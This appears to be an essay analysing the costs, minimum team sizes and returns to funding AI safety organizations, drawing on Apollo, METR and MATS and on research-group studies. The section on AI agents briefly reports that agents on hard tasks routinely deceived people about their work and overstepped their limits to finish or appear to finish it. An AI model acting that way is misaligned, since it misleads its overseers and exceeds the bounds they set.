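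Some training and outreach has almost no fixed cost because somebody else has paid it. A workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, uses the conference's audience and building, so returns can diminish almost from the start. In the Center for AI Safety's model, a $110,000 NeurIPS workshop produces 360 quality-adjusted research years (years of research weighted by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance). A hypothetical version with $75,000 less prize money costs $35,000 and still produces 250, so the last $75,000 does about a fifth as much per dollar as the first $35,000. These benefits are modeled estimates, and the Center warns that such models may leave out threshold effects.

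### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, opened in November 2023. In November 2024 it publicly released dozens of evaluations and published a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, conducted jointly with its American counterpart. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The institute therefore took at most about a year to become useful.

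A count of the field in September 2025 put the institute's staff at about 50 on technical work and 25 on governance, though its compiler guessed many such figures from websites. A private group would struggle to open at that size. A ministry already has offices, lawyers and a payroll department, so a new institute within it pays only part of their setup cost. The institute can also use the government's authority when it asks companies for access. Closing it would save money on future salaries and computing, but a later government that wanted to restart the work would have to recruit specialists again and renegotiate that access.

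### What a closure would recover

| Program | Paid once | Paid every year | Keeps some value after closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research organization | Registration, recruiting, early research | Salaries, rent, administration | Reserves, published work, some intellectual property |
| Technical base | Timed tasks, testing software, agreements on access | Computing, security, maintenance | Released tasks and software, computers it owns |
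| Talent program | Selection methods, curriculum, mentor network | Permanent staff, then stipends, housing and computing for each cohort | Unspent grants, trained alumni |
| Government institute | Recruiting, secure systems, agreements with companies | Salaries, computing, maintenance | Staff and equipment that other departments can use |

Most of a program's one-time costs are sunk. Spending on recruiting and negotiation produces nothing the program can resell, and a company that trusted one evaluator won't automatically trust the next.

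Research knowledge can sometimes be sold. When Apollo became a company in January 2026, it hired a valuation firm and paid the nonprofit behind it the assessed value of the nonprofit's intellectual property (Apollo Research, 2026). But the buyer was the same team, which already knew how to use what it bought. A charity that closed and dismissed its staff would probably find few buyers for its half-finished code.

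When a research group closes, its funder can't recover the money spent on training researchers, but most of that money still does some good if they join other safety groups. If they go to work on something else, the field loses the benefit of their training too.

### The work that isn't research

Researchers who start an organization often underestimate how much of the first year goes to work other than research. Someone has to form a board, decide who can approve spending, register for tax, write contracts, protect personal data and keep people on the same project informed about each other's work. If the founders hire only researchers, the founder who knows the research best may end up doing the accounts.

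The paperwork MATS lists publicly includes bylaws, articles of incorporation, a tax exemption application and a whistleblower policy. MATS has also set up a second company in the UK. A group of five needs most of the same documents as a group of fifty.

Fundraising is a larger burden. Eighteen months after launch, Apollo had solved most of its early problems, but its leaders still spent so much time raising money that their technical work and management suffered. They wanted recurring commitments of at least $1 million. Several short grants can take more of the leaders' time than one long grant of the same total, because they have to raise each one separately, and this time doesn't appear in the budget.

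Some of this work also comes later. Apollo Research did not advertise for its first legal and compliance manager until the end of 2025, and METR hired an experienced chief operating officer in 2026. New offices add more of this work. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported three people in a new San Francisco office, with a Washington office to follow in June. A three-person office needs a lease and someone to run it, and both are easier to justify if the office grows to ten or more people, as Apollo intended.

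Higher salaries can raise the minimum viable scale even if the research stays the same. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff and that its fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree. If a group needs eight specialists and each salary rises by $50,000, its minimum annual budget rises by $400,000.

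### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

Soon after launching Apollo in 2023, Hobbhahn argued that AI safety needed many more organizations. Existing groups were turning away applicants who could have done useful work, and he thought they couldn't grow fast enough to absorb them. His best guess was that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places, though he admitted he had no solid method for estimating this. Independent research was a poor substitute, because few people with families or established careers would take the risk.

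He also thought that little would be lost if a new group closed, because its staff could take their experience to another one, and many of them would otherwise never have worked on AI safety. He suggested a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, for groups of up to five. In effect, he was arguing that the minimum viable scale was at most $1.5 million and that little of the money would be sunk.

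The usual objections were that the field lacked good research plans, mentors and people to run operations. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that operations had turned out to be easier than he feared. He acknowledged his bias as a founder. Apollo later hired and trained staff quickly, which partly supports him, but his argument left out the time its leaders lost to fundraising.

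He wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. Judging by the 2025 count, it grew from about 400 people in 2022 to about 1,100, while his target would have taken it past 12,000. The compiler found 68 active technical organizations and fitted growth rates of 24% a year for organizations and 21% for their staff, so new groups appeared at least as fast as existing ones expanded. More than half of the technical groups had five people or fewer.

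These small groups show that a team can exist at that size, though many are inside universities that pay part of their fixed costs. The count excludes many academics who don't describe their work as AI safety, and it can't show whether Hobbhahn's argument caused any of the growth. People also dispute whether the new groups lowered the quality of the field.

### Sharing the fixed costs

Most of the groups described here spent their first years inside a larger organization. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative sponsored MATS until 2024, and Rethink Priorities, a research charity, sponsored Apollo. Under this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives a new group's grants and handles its legal and financial administration, usually for a percentage of the grants.

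A percentage fee turns a fixed cost into one that grows with the budget. Suppose a group would pay $200,000 a year to run its own administration, while a sponsor charges 8% of the budget. With a budget of $1 million, the sponsor costs $80,000. At $2.5 million the two options cost the same, and a larger group saves money by leaving. Apollo's reasons for leaving its sponsor fit this pattern, since it expected lower costs as well as more freedom. The founders intended to leave after 6 to 12 months, but announced their departure more than two and a half years after the launch.

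A program can be even smaller if another organization hosts it. Vanessa Kosoy leads a small group that works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment. ALTER (2026), an Israeli nonprofit, pays her salary from separate grants that run until about the end of 2027, so her work doesn't need its own administration. But all the programs that share a host depend on it. If ALTER closed, Kosoy would need a new employer even if her grants continued.

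Shared offices such as LISA in London and Constellation in Berkeley let several groups split the rent and, perhaps more usefully, let their researchers work near one another. Incubators help earlier, by matching founders with complementary skills and advising them on strategy. MATS added a track for founders in 2026, so people can now meet colleagues, test a research plan and prepare an organization before renting an office.

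AI companies cover some of safety programs' computing costs. MATS lists gifts of credits and software access worth $35,000 from Anthropic, $100,000 from Google and $120,000 from OpenAI. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access for its evaluations, research and engineering. This keeps METR's budget lower than its true costs. A company that METR evaluates could raise METR's expenses by ending the free access, so a funder who wants an independent evaluator may have to be ready to pay the difference.

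### Do AI agents make the smallest useful team smaller?

AI agents should reduce the staff a program needs, at least for programming. In December 2024 Apollo reported that language models had substantially sped up building and running its evaluations. METR found in 2026 that agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The agents were much worse at strategic judgment. On hard tasks they also routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it, so a program still needs someone competent to check their work.

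Both organizations have kept hiring instead of shrinking. Apollo Research was hiring research scientists and software engineers a year after its report on faster tools, and METR said in 2026 that it had hired more researchers and moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. This doesn't show how small a team could be, because when agents make each researcher more productive, a well-funded group has a reason to hire more researchers, while a new group might manage with fewer.

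Suppose a team of eight spends 60% of its time writing code and running experiments, and agents cut the time for that part by three-quarters. The same work then takes 4.4 people, so five can do it. If each person costs $250,000 a year, the original team costs $2 million. Five people cost $1.25 million, and computing at MATS's rate of $8,000 a month each adds $480,000, for a total of $1.73 million. Staff falls by 38%, but the bill falls by only 14%. If computing costs more than $12,500 a month per person, the smaller team is more expensive.

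MATS now budgets more for a fellow's computing than for the fellow's stipend, though the computing allowance covers experiments as well as agents, and a fellow's needs may differ from a senior engineer's. Agents do little for work that needs a trusted person, such as persuading a company to grant access or taking legal responsibility for a grant. A program needs a minimum number of staff for these tasks, even if agents speed up its programming.

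A program that uses AI agents to spend more on computing and less on staff should be cheaper to reopen after a closure, even if the agents save no money while it runs. A funder can stop renting computing at the end of the month and start again a year later, but an engineer who leaves may not come back. This advantage depends on someone who understands the research still being available.

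## Is there a critical mass below which a research group fails?

More than half of technical AI safety groups have five people or fewer, and a small budget cut could leave some of them with three or four. Critical mass is the number of people below which a group or field loses quality or members because there are too few colleagues. Research may get worse because people have fewer colleagues to learn from, or people may leave because they don't want to work in a group that small. Most of the commonly quoted figures for critical mass concern quality, although they often sound like predictions about survival.

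### How colleagues could raise quality

*Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) borrows a method from statistical physics. In its model, each of *N* researchers contributes *a* alone, and each pair of colleagues adds *b* by working together. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the group's total strength is *aN* + *bN*(*N* − 1)/2. The group's quality is its strength per head, (*a* − *b*/2) + (*b*/2)*N*, which rises linearly with group size. Total strength contains a term in *N*², so each new member adds more than the one before. For example, if each researcher produces one unit alone and adds a tenth of a unit to every colleague's output, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2.

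Because people can work closely with only a limited number of colleagues, a group splits into subgroups beyond some size *C*, which Kenna and Berche call the upper critical mass. Newcomers then work mainly with one subgroup, and quality per head rises slowly or levels off as the group grows. The slope of quality per head against group size beyond *C* is proportional to 1/*C*², so it should be close to zero in fields where *C* is large.

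The lower critical mass is the group size at which one more researcher would add as much as they would in a large group. If quality per head is flat beyond *C*, a newcomer to a large group adds that group's quality per head, (*a* − *b*/2) + (*b*/2)*C*. A newcomer to a smaller group of *N* people adds roughly (*a* − *b*/2) + *bN*. The two are equal when *N* = *C*/2, so a newcomer adds more to a medium-sized group than to a large one only if the medium-sized group has more than *C*/2 people.

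For British university statistics groups, the fitted quality per head is about 15 + 1.9*N* in a group of *N* people up to the upper critical mass, and about 51 beyond it. Adding one statistician therefore raises total strength by 36 in a group of five, 66 in a group of thirteen and 51 in a large group. Once a small group reaches about nine people, it gains more from an extra statistician than a large group does.

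The lower critical mass is advice about hiring. Kenna and Berche write that groups below it are vulnerable to extinction, but their derivation doesn't involve closures, and their data cover only groups that existed in one year. The closest they come to evidence is in chemistry, where the smallest British group had ten people and they infer that most smaller ones had already disappeared. A later review, *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015), accepts that quality doesn't jump at the lower critical mass and calls the threshold "not directly perceptible or measurable".

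The advice also assumes that people arrive one at a time. If *M* people arrive together, the cutoff falls by *M*/2. A group of four statisticians is a poor place to add one person, but a better place than a large group to add eleven at once. Kenna and Berche's first paper, *The extensive nature of group quality* (2010), likewise finds that moving staff into a very small group helps only if enough of them move at once. The next-dollar rule fails for the same reason, since it considers funding one dollar at a time.

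### What the British scores show

The data come from the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded research at British universities. Kenna and Berche turned the grades into a score using the weights that decided English research funding. World-leading work gets full weight, internationally excellent work three-sevenths, internationally recognized work one-seventh, and the rest zero. A group whose work was all world-leading would score 100. A "group" here means the staff a university submitted in one subject, which is closer to a department than to a laboratory.

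For each subject, they fitted two connected straight lines relating scores to group size, and estimated the meeting point from the data. In applied mathematics, which had 45 groups of one to about 80 people, the lines meet at 12.5 people and account for 74% of the variation in scores.

| Subject | Upper critical mass | Lower critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 4 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
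| Economics | 11 ± 3 | 5 ± 1 |
| Applied mathematics | 13 ± 2 | 6 ± 1 |
| Statistics and operational research | 18 ± 6 | 9 ± 3 |
| Biology | 21 ± 4 | 10 ± 2 |
| Physics | 25 ± 5 | 13 ± 2 |
| Medical sciences | 41 ± 8 | 20 ± 4 |
| Computer science | 11, 33 or 49 | 6, 16 or 25 |

Computer science, probably the nearest of these subjects to AI safety, has three possible meeting points that fit almost equally well. Kenna and Berche think the subject combines several fields with different ways of working. They left out engineering because they saw no clear pattern in it.

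In *Statistics of statisticians*, Kenna and Berche (2011) estimated a lower critical mass of nine people and an upper one of about 18 for teams in statistics and operational research (the mathematics of planning and logistics). About a quarter of the 29 teams were below the lower value, and only five exceeded the upper one. Kenna and Berche concluded that the subject needed more investment.

That estimate is shaky. Kenna and Berche excluded a thirtieth submission, made jointly by Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities, because two universities are not one group. That is reasonable, but the submission was the largest of all and scored below average, and including it makes the fitted line for large groups slope downward. Even without it, the change of slope is not statistically significant (*P* = 0.2), and a smooth cubic curve accounts for 61% of the variation, compared with 60% for the two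 lines. Larger groups clearly scored better on average, but the data don't show where the benefit stops.

Many groups also scored far from the average for their size. Nottingham, with nine statisticians, scored 46, while Southampton, with 29, scored 41. Greenwich submitted two people and got the same score as Salford, which submitted almost ten.

### Does size cause quality?

Studies that used citation counts found no critical mass. Berche and colleagues concede this but argue that citations don't measure quality. In physics, citation impact per head had a correlation of only 0.48 with the panels' quality scores, but that doesn't show which measure is better. The choice of measure also matters less than it seems to, because Berche and colleagues' theory has no sudden drop in quality either. Neither kind of evidence gives a funder a size below which research becomes worthless.

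Good groups also attract good people and money, so quality might make groups larger. Kenna and Berche reply that quality and size would then rise together until groups reached the highest possible score, but in most subjects the line relating quality to size bends long before that. They accept that success has some effect on size. Their reply isn't very convincing, because a university may stop expanding an excellent department when it runs out of students to teach, and the line would bend then too. A better test would follow the same groups as they gained and lost staff.

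Panels may also favor large departments, whose names they are more likely to know. The authors assume that the assessment was fair and say that the clear pattern in the results supports this, but a consistent bias would also produce a clear pattern. They showed that the result for applied mathematics barely changes under the 2010 funding weights, or when they exclude the two groups with the highest sizes and scores, but neither check would detect a bias toward large departments.

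Fixed costs could also make research quality per head rise with department size, even if colleagues never help each other. If every department has the same amount of administration, each person in a small one loses more research time to it.

It is hard to tell from the statistics scores whether fixed costs or Kenna and Berche's explanation is right. Across the 29 teams, a fixed-cost curve accounts for about 40% of the variation, compared with 60% for the two lines. Most of that gap comes from the two people at Greenwich, who scored much higher than the fixed-cost curve predicts. Without them, the curve accounts for about 56%. So the scores don't show whether a small group could catch up just by sharing an administrator.

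### Small laboratories and small teams

Laboratories show little sign of increasing returns. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked heads of British life-science laboratories how many people worked for them, and counted the papers that 398 of them had published in five years. Laboratories twice as large published about 48% more papers. The reason seems to be that the head accounts for about ten papers, at least in small laboratories, while each other member adds about two, regardless of the laboratory's size.

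On these figures, funding more small laboratories yields more papers for the money, unless the other members cost less than a fifth as much as the head. Studies of grant income support the same conclusion. Cook and colleagues report a Canadian analysis in which output rose with funding, but weakly and less than proportionally. They also cite an analysis by Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health, in which output per laboratory peaked at about $750,000 a year and then fell. Berg gave no statistical evidence for the peak, so it is safer to conclude only that poorly funded laboratories are fairly productive. All these laboratories were already running, usually inside institutions that paid many of their fixed costs, so they are better evidence about adding a fifth person than about opening an independent institute.

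The wider literature doesn't settle the question. Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues (2017), in *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, reviewed 60 studies. Among the twelve that reached a single verdict on teams or laboratories, three found increasing returns, three diminishing returns and three constant returns. Two found that returns first rose and then fell, and one was unclear. Whole universities and institutes showed increasing returns more often, which is what one would expect if they share buildings and support staff. The reviewers recommend deciding case by case. (They list Kenna and Berche among those who found that quality eventually falls with size, but in most subjects it only levels off.)

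Small teams may also do a different kind of work. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017; later version in *Nature*, 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They scored how disruptive each work was on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is high when later papers cite the work without citing its sources, and low when they cite both. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited 5% of papers, but their papers were 72% more likely to be highly disruptive. About two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes.

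Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the index is unreliable. A paper with a long reference list tends to score closer to zero because many later papers cite something on the list. Most papers also have nearly the same score, so ranking them exaggerates tiny differences. After adjusting for this, they found a very small effect of team size, which became positive at eight authors. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reply that Petersen's group counted only five years of citations, and that small teams' papers take longer to attract attention. With ten or more years of citations, larger teams again look less disruptive. This answers the objection about the effect's direction, but not the one about its small size.

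This dispute is only loosely related to critical mass, because a team here means the people who wrote one paper. A department of thirty researchers can write papers in pairs and get the benefits of both a large group and small teams. Wu and colleagues also found exceptions in engineering and computing, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences that the data didn't cover. And small teams that acknowledged grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, so a funder can't assume that funding small teams will produce unusual ideas.

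### How one departure can empty a group

A group can collapse even if its research is good. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied decisions that depend on how many other people make the same choice. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a crowd of 100 people, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the person who broke the window.

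Granovetter suggested that people leave boring lectures in the same way. Around the same time, the economist Thomas Schelling developed a similar model and applied it to attendance at faculty seminars, among other things, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*. The same reasoning could easily apply to people leaving jobs.

Suppose each of six researchers will stay in their group only if enough others stay, and the minimum numbers they need are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. All six stay at first, because each has five colleagues. Then the one who needs no colleagues takes a job abroad. The remaining five have four colleagues each, so the one who needs five leaves. That leaves three colleagues each, and the one who needs four leaves. This continues until the researcher who needs only one colleague has none and leaves too.

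The outcome depends heavily on who leaves first. If the researcher who needs five colleagues leaves first, the other five all stay. If the one who needs two leaves first, three others follow and two remain. If the most demanding researcher had needed four colleagues instead of five, the group would have survived even the loss of the person who needed nobody. A funder would see two nearly identical teams of six respond to the same departure in completely different ways.

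A funder who cuts one salary from a team of six may therefore intend only to adjust the program's share of funding, but end up closing it. In Kenna and Berche's model, losing one person reduces output by a predictable amount and doesn't cause this kind of collapse. The collapse can also happen without increasing returns, because people may leave when they lose the company of colleagues, or when they take a resignation as a sign that the funding is about to end.

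Granovetter warns against inferring what a group's members wanted from what the group did. Nobody in the example above had lost faith in their work, and five people left because somebody else did. But when a whole team ends, as the Agent Foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did, outsiders may assume that everyone had lost faith in the work.

Rebuilding the group is easier if someone is willing to start alone, because the others can then return as the group reaches the size each of them requires. Otherwise, a funder has to recruit several people at once, each of whom will come only if the others do, and some of their skills may have faded in the meantime.

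The model takes people's preferences as given and assumes that everybody can see what everybody else is doing. Real researchers also have contracts, families and other offers, and a close collaborator's departure probably matters more to them than a stranger's. In one version, Granovetter gives friends more influence than strangers and finds that this can stop a riot that would otherwise have included everyone. He works out what follows from assumed thresholds and doesn't measure real ones.

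### What carries over to AI safety groups

The exact numbers from other fields can't be applied to AI safety, because it includes work that resembles both pure mathematics, where the lower critical mass is at most two, and computer science, where it could be as high as 25. Apollo started with eight people and Timaeus with four. Both would have been below the critical mass for statisticians, but both grew. Two successes are weak evidence because groups that failed early are harder to notice.

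The estimates give a rough range for how much a team would lose from a cut. If a funder halves a team of eight, the team keeps about 30% of its strength based on the applied mathematics scores, or 37% based on the statistics scores. Based on the laboratory figures, it keeps about two-thirds of its papers, as long as its leader stays. The better comparison depends on how the team works. Eight people who build one set of evaluations together probably depend on each other more than eight lecturers who share a corridor, whereas a senior theorist with seven assistants is more like the laboratory.

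AI safety groups may also need fewer members, because many share offices with other groups or work with people elsewhere. Kenna and Berche count collaboration outside the university as part of each person's individual strength, so their critical mass applies to groups whose members already have the outside contacts normal in their subject. Three researchers in a shared office such as LISA or Constellation may be better off than three in a building by themselves, although if several groups in the same office lose their funding together, they also lose each other as neighbors.

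None of these studies examined AI safety groups, and neither Kenna and Berche nor Cook and colleagues tracked which small groups closed. A claim that an AI safety team needs, say, six people to survive would need that kind of evidence. It is easier to investigate when departures from a particular team would lead others to leave. Before cutting a post, a funder can ask the team's leader which departures would make others reconsider staying, and staff may answer more frankly if someone other than the funder asks.

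## Do returns rise or fall as the whole field grows?

A program can have a threshold even when its field has none. A field that spends $400 million a year could contain a hundred theory groups that each need $4 million to open. One more group would add only 1% to the field's spending, and any smooth curve of returns is nearly straight over so small a step. Conversely, every group may have diminishing returns while the field has increasing returns, because each new group produces tools that the others use.

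Whether the field's returns rise or fall with its size affects what a funder should do when others leave. Suppose several foundations stop funding theory because they now expect short timelines. If returns to theory as a whole diminish, each remaining dollar does more good, so the next funder has a reason to stay. If returns increase, each departure makes the remaining work less valuable, and the next funder has a reason to leave too. A whole line of research could then lose its funders, much as one resignation can lead the rest of a team to leave.

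### The logarithmic rule

The neglectedness criterion rests on the usual assumption that a field's progress rises with the logarithm of total effort. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount of progress, so the next dollar does half as much good in a field twice the size.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a reason to expect returns to fall as a field grows. He assumes that a field contains many separate problems, that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are as valuable on average as easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Suppose ten problems cost about $1 million each, ten cost about $10 million each and ten cost about $100 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest spend about $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next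 ten and $1 billion on the last ten, and get about the same benefit from each group.

The result doesn't depend much on how well researchers choose their problems. If they know how hard and how valuable every problem is, and start with those that offer the most benefit for the effort, returns are still roughly logarithmic over a middle range. If they know nothing and work on everything at once, they still solve the easiest problems first. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheets, 100 problems are each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers divide their effort equally among those still unsolved. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort then cuts the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that even this gap is realistic, because it arises from running out of problems, and real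 research usually opens up new questions.

Some historical evidence supports a logarithmic curve. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, which is the pattern such a curve produces. Cotton-Barratt finds the same pattern in the number of new drugs approved in the United States, though he concedes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not fully explain it.

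*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that the low-hanging fruit argument largely assumes its conclusion. Returns fall as steeply as that argument implies only if lines of inquiry differ in promise by orders of magnitude, which has to be shown. The record for drugs is at least consistent with such differences, but AI safety has too few solved problems to check.

The field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. If the rule holds for AI safety and total effort grew in proportion to headcount, one more person in 2025 added 36% as much as one more in 2022. The field would have to reach about 3,000 people to gain as much again as it did between 2022 and 2025.

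The rule also helps to estimate what a grant changes. If nobody funds a piece of research today, somebody will often do it later, so much of a grant's effect is to bring progress forward. In Cotton-Barratt's medical example, if funding grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each extra 3% of funding adds about 0.6 months. To value a grant, a funder can estimate how far ahead of its normal course the grant puts the field in each later year. A funder who expects short timelines has fewer later years to count, but also less reason to think anyone else would have done the work in time.

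Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and near the end, where they may be lower. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. If AI safety follows the square root, one more person in 2025 added 60% as much as in 2022, compared with 36% under the logarithm. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress.

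A square root still means diminishing returns. Some people suspect that AI safety's first $100 million, or its first 100 people, had increasing returns. Those figures come from an aside in an online discussion, by someone who offered no data and whose main guess was that returns are roughly logarithmic at every size. Even if the figures are right, the field grew past them years ago, though a new branch with twenty people might still have increasing returns.

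### The logistic success curve

The funder's ultimate aim may be for advanced AI to arrive without a catastrophe, rather than progress itself. In that case, returns depend on how much additional effort raises the chance of success, and they can increase as total effort grows.

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017, an investor asks a security expert to advise a drone company whose chief executive doesn't take security seriously. She hopes this will raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert answers that success follows a logistic curve, on which effort multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against, good advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to 1, which is still almost no chance of success.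 The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15% chance to 47%.

The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If each unit of effort adds 1 to the log-odds, it multiplies the odds by about 2.72. One unit raises a 1% chance to 2.7% and a 50% chance to 73%. Starting from 1%, the first seven units add 1.7, 4.3, 9.9, 18.7, 24.4, 20.3 and 11.4 percentage points. The chance of success rises with effort at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 50%, so returns increase up to that point and diminish after it.

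Two funders can therefore agree on how much a project improves the odds of success but value it very differently. A funder who thinks success has a 50% chance sees fourteen times as much benefit as one who thinks it has a 1% chance. The pessimist also faces the problem of the weekend course on a much larger scale. Five units of effort raise a 1% chance to 60%, an average of about 12 percentage points per unit, but a donor who judges by the first unit sees a gain of less than 2.

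Economists who study conflict use a similar curve. According to Ewerhart, accounts of military practice suggest that extra troops bring increasing returns to an outnumbered side and diminishing returns to one that is ahead. A logistic formula that bases the chance of winning on the difference between the two forces fits this pattern, but the most popular formula, which uses their ratio, doesn't. Hirshleifer (1989) compared the two formulas in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*.

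### How the answer depends on the assumption

The logistic curve bends upward at first because it assumes that each equal increase in effort adds the same amount to the log-odds, so the fiftieth $10 million multiplies the odds by as much as the first. This assumption is doubtful if researchers solve the easy problems first.

Suppose instead that progress follows the logarithmic rule, and that each unit of progress adds the same amount to the log-odds of success. The odds are then proportional to effort raised to some power *k*, which is a version of the ratio formula from the study of conflict. The chance of success is *cE*ᵏ/(1 + *cE*ᵏ), where *E* is effort and *c* is a constant. Differentiating twice shows that returns increase only while the chance of success is below (*k* − 1)/(2*k*). When *k* is 1 or less, returns diminish from the start. When *k* is 2, they increase until the chance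 reaches 25%. The turning point approaches 50% only when *k* is very large.

Chance of success, starting from 1% at today's effort:

| Effort, as a multiple of today's | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 4.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 20 | 4.3% | 17% | 80% |

So a funder who thinks success is unlikely should ask whether doubling the field's effort would more than double the odds of success. Pessimism alone is no reason to expect increasing returns. Nobody has measured *k*, and one number may not describe the whole field.

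Uncertainty about the problem's difficulty also flattens the curve. Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that researchers solve completely once effort passes an unknown threshold, and not at all before. If the threshold is equally likely to fall within each doubling of effort over a wide range, each doubling adds the same chance of success, which gives the logarithmic rule again. The power formula also leads to this rule, whatever *k* is, if the funder is unsure of *c* over a wide enough range.

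Returns increase in the threshold model only if the next doubling of the field is more than twice as likely to reach the threshold as the last one was, because it costs twice as much. To expect this, a funder would need to be fairly confident that the field is far short of the threshold but could reach it with, say, ten times the effort. Many pessimists think the problem is hard but have no view that specific.

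### Reasons for either answer

Returns might increase as the field grows because of specialization and shared tools such as METR's Hawk. A field of a thousand people can employ someone who only checks other people's statistics, which a field of ten can hardly do.

Some equipment is too expensive for any one group. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* compares AI safety with particle physics, where laboratories pooled their money to build facilities such as CERN. It says independent AI safety researchers and small groups are mostly limited to models about as large as GPT-2, an early language model, and proposes starting with small collaborations between disciplines until there are enough of them to support a large shared project. The essay contains no measurements, but it does describe a case where a large project met opposition from other scientists. In the 1990s, prominent American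 physicists outside particle physics told Congress that a planned particle collider would take money from their work, and the government cancelled the collider. A shared facility can bring increasing returns to its users while the rest of the field loses funding.

A stronger reason to expect increasing returns is that AI safety may be a problem where partial solutions don't help. The security expert in MIRI's dialogue says that an outside adviser can't make a new operating system secure, and that the project would need three experienced professionals working on it full-time, one of them a cofounder, because an attacker needs only one weak part. Road safety is different because seat belts in one car save lives even if other cars don't have them. Vaccines for a new pandemic are more like the operating system. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million hardly changes the chance of vaccinating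 billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might. Even then, an early million can be worth a lot if its results persuade governments to spend the rest.

AI safety probably contains both kinds of problem. Fixing each flaw that testers find in a chatbot makes it a little safer, but a proof that covers 90% of the ways a system could deceive its owners may be worth little if the system can find the other 10%.

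The main reasons for diminishing returns are that the best ideas and people come first and that good mentors are scarce. People who have worried about AI for years join as soon as there is a job or a course to apply for, so later recruits tend to have thought about it less. Newcomers also need time from experienced researchers, who take years to train. If newcomers arrive faster than mentors, each newcomer gets less attention.

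The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because the first people to join were the most interested, not necessarily the most able. Most capable researchers have never worked on AI safety, and until recently universities hardly recognized it as a subject. The next thousand people to join could be better than the last thousand if the field becomes respectable enough to attract these researchers.

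### The dispute over dilution

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, made that argument in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He wants the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, or 33% to 78% a year. He estimates that the number of working researchers is growing by 25% a year, enough for a sixfold increase over the same period. Applications to MATS are growing faster than that, so he thinks the field is short of training programs and people to found organizations. Meanwhile, he says, the leading AI companies have been growing two- or threefold a year.

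Kidd blames some of the slow growth on a 2022 memo that warned mass recruitment would dilute the field's quality. He writes that he doesn't really understand the worry. If weak candidates arrive, grantmakers and advanced programs can keep their standards high, online forums can moderate more strictly, and funders can slow the growth as a last resort. He expects the field to do more good in total even if the average researcher gets worse. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since his organization trains newcomers.

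His last claim is correct as long as newcomers don't make everyone else's work worse. If 100 people each produce one unit and 100 newcomers each produce half a unit, the average falls to 0.75 but the total rises from 100 to 150. The total would fall only if the newcomers reduced the original researchers' output by more than half.

Kidd's main critic, who has evaluated grants for years, argued that newcomers can do this sort of damage. Applicants a program tries to filter out learn to look like the ones it wants, which makes every test less reliable, and some openly push for lower standards. The critic compared this to elite universities, where students and staff whom earlier generations wouldn't have admitted push for easier admission and higher grades. Kidd replied that he had felt little such pressure from rejected applicants, and that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four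 years.

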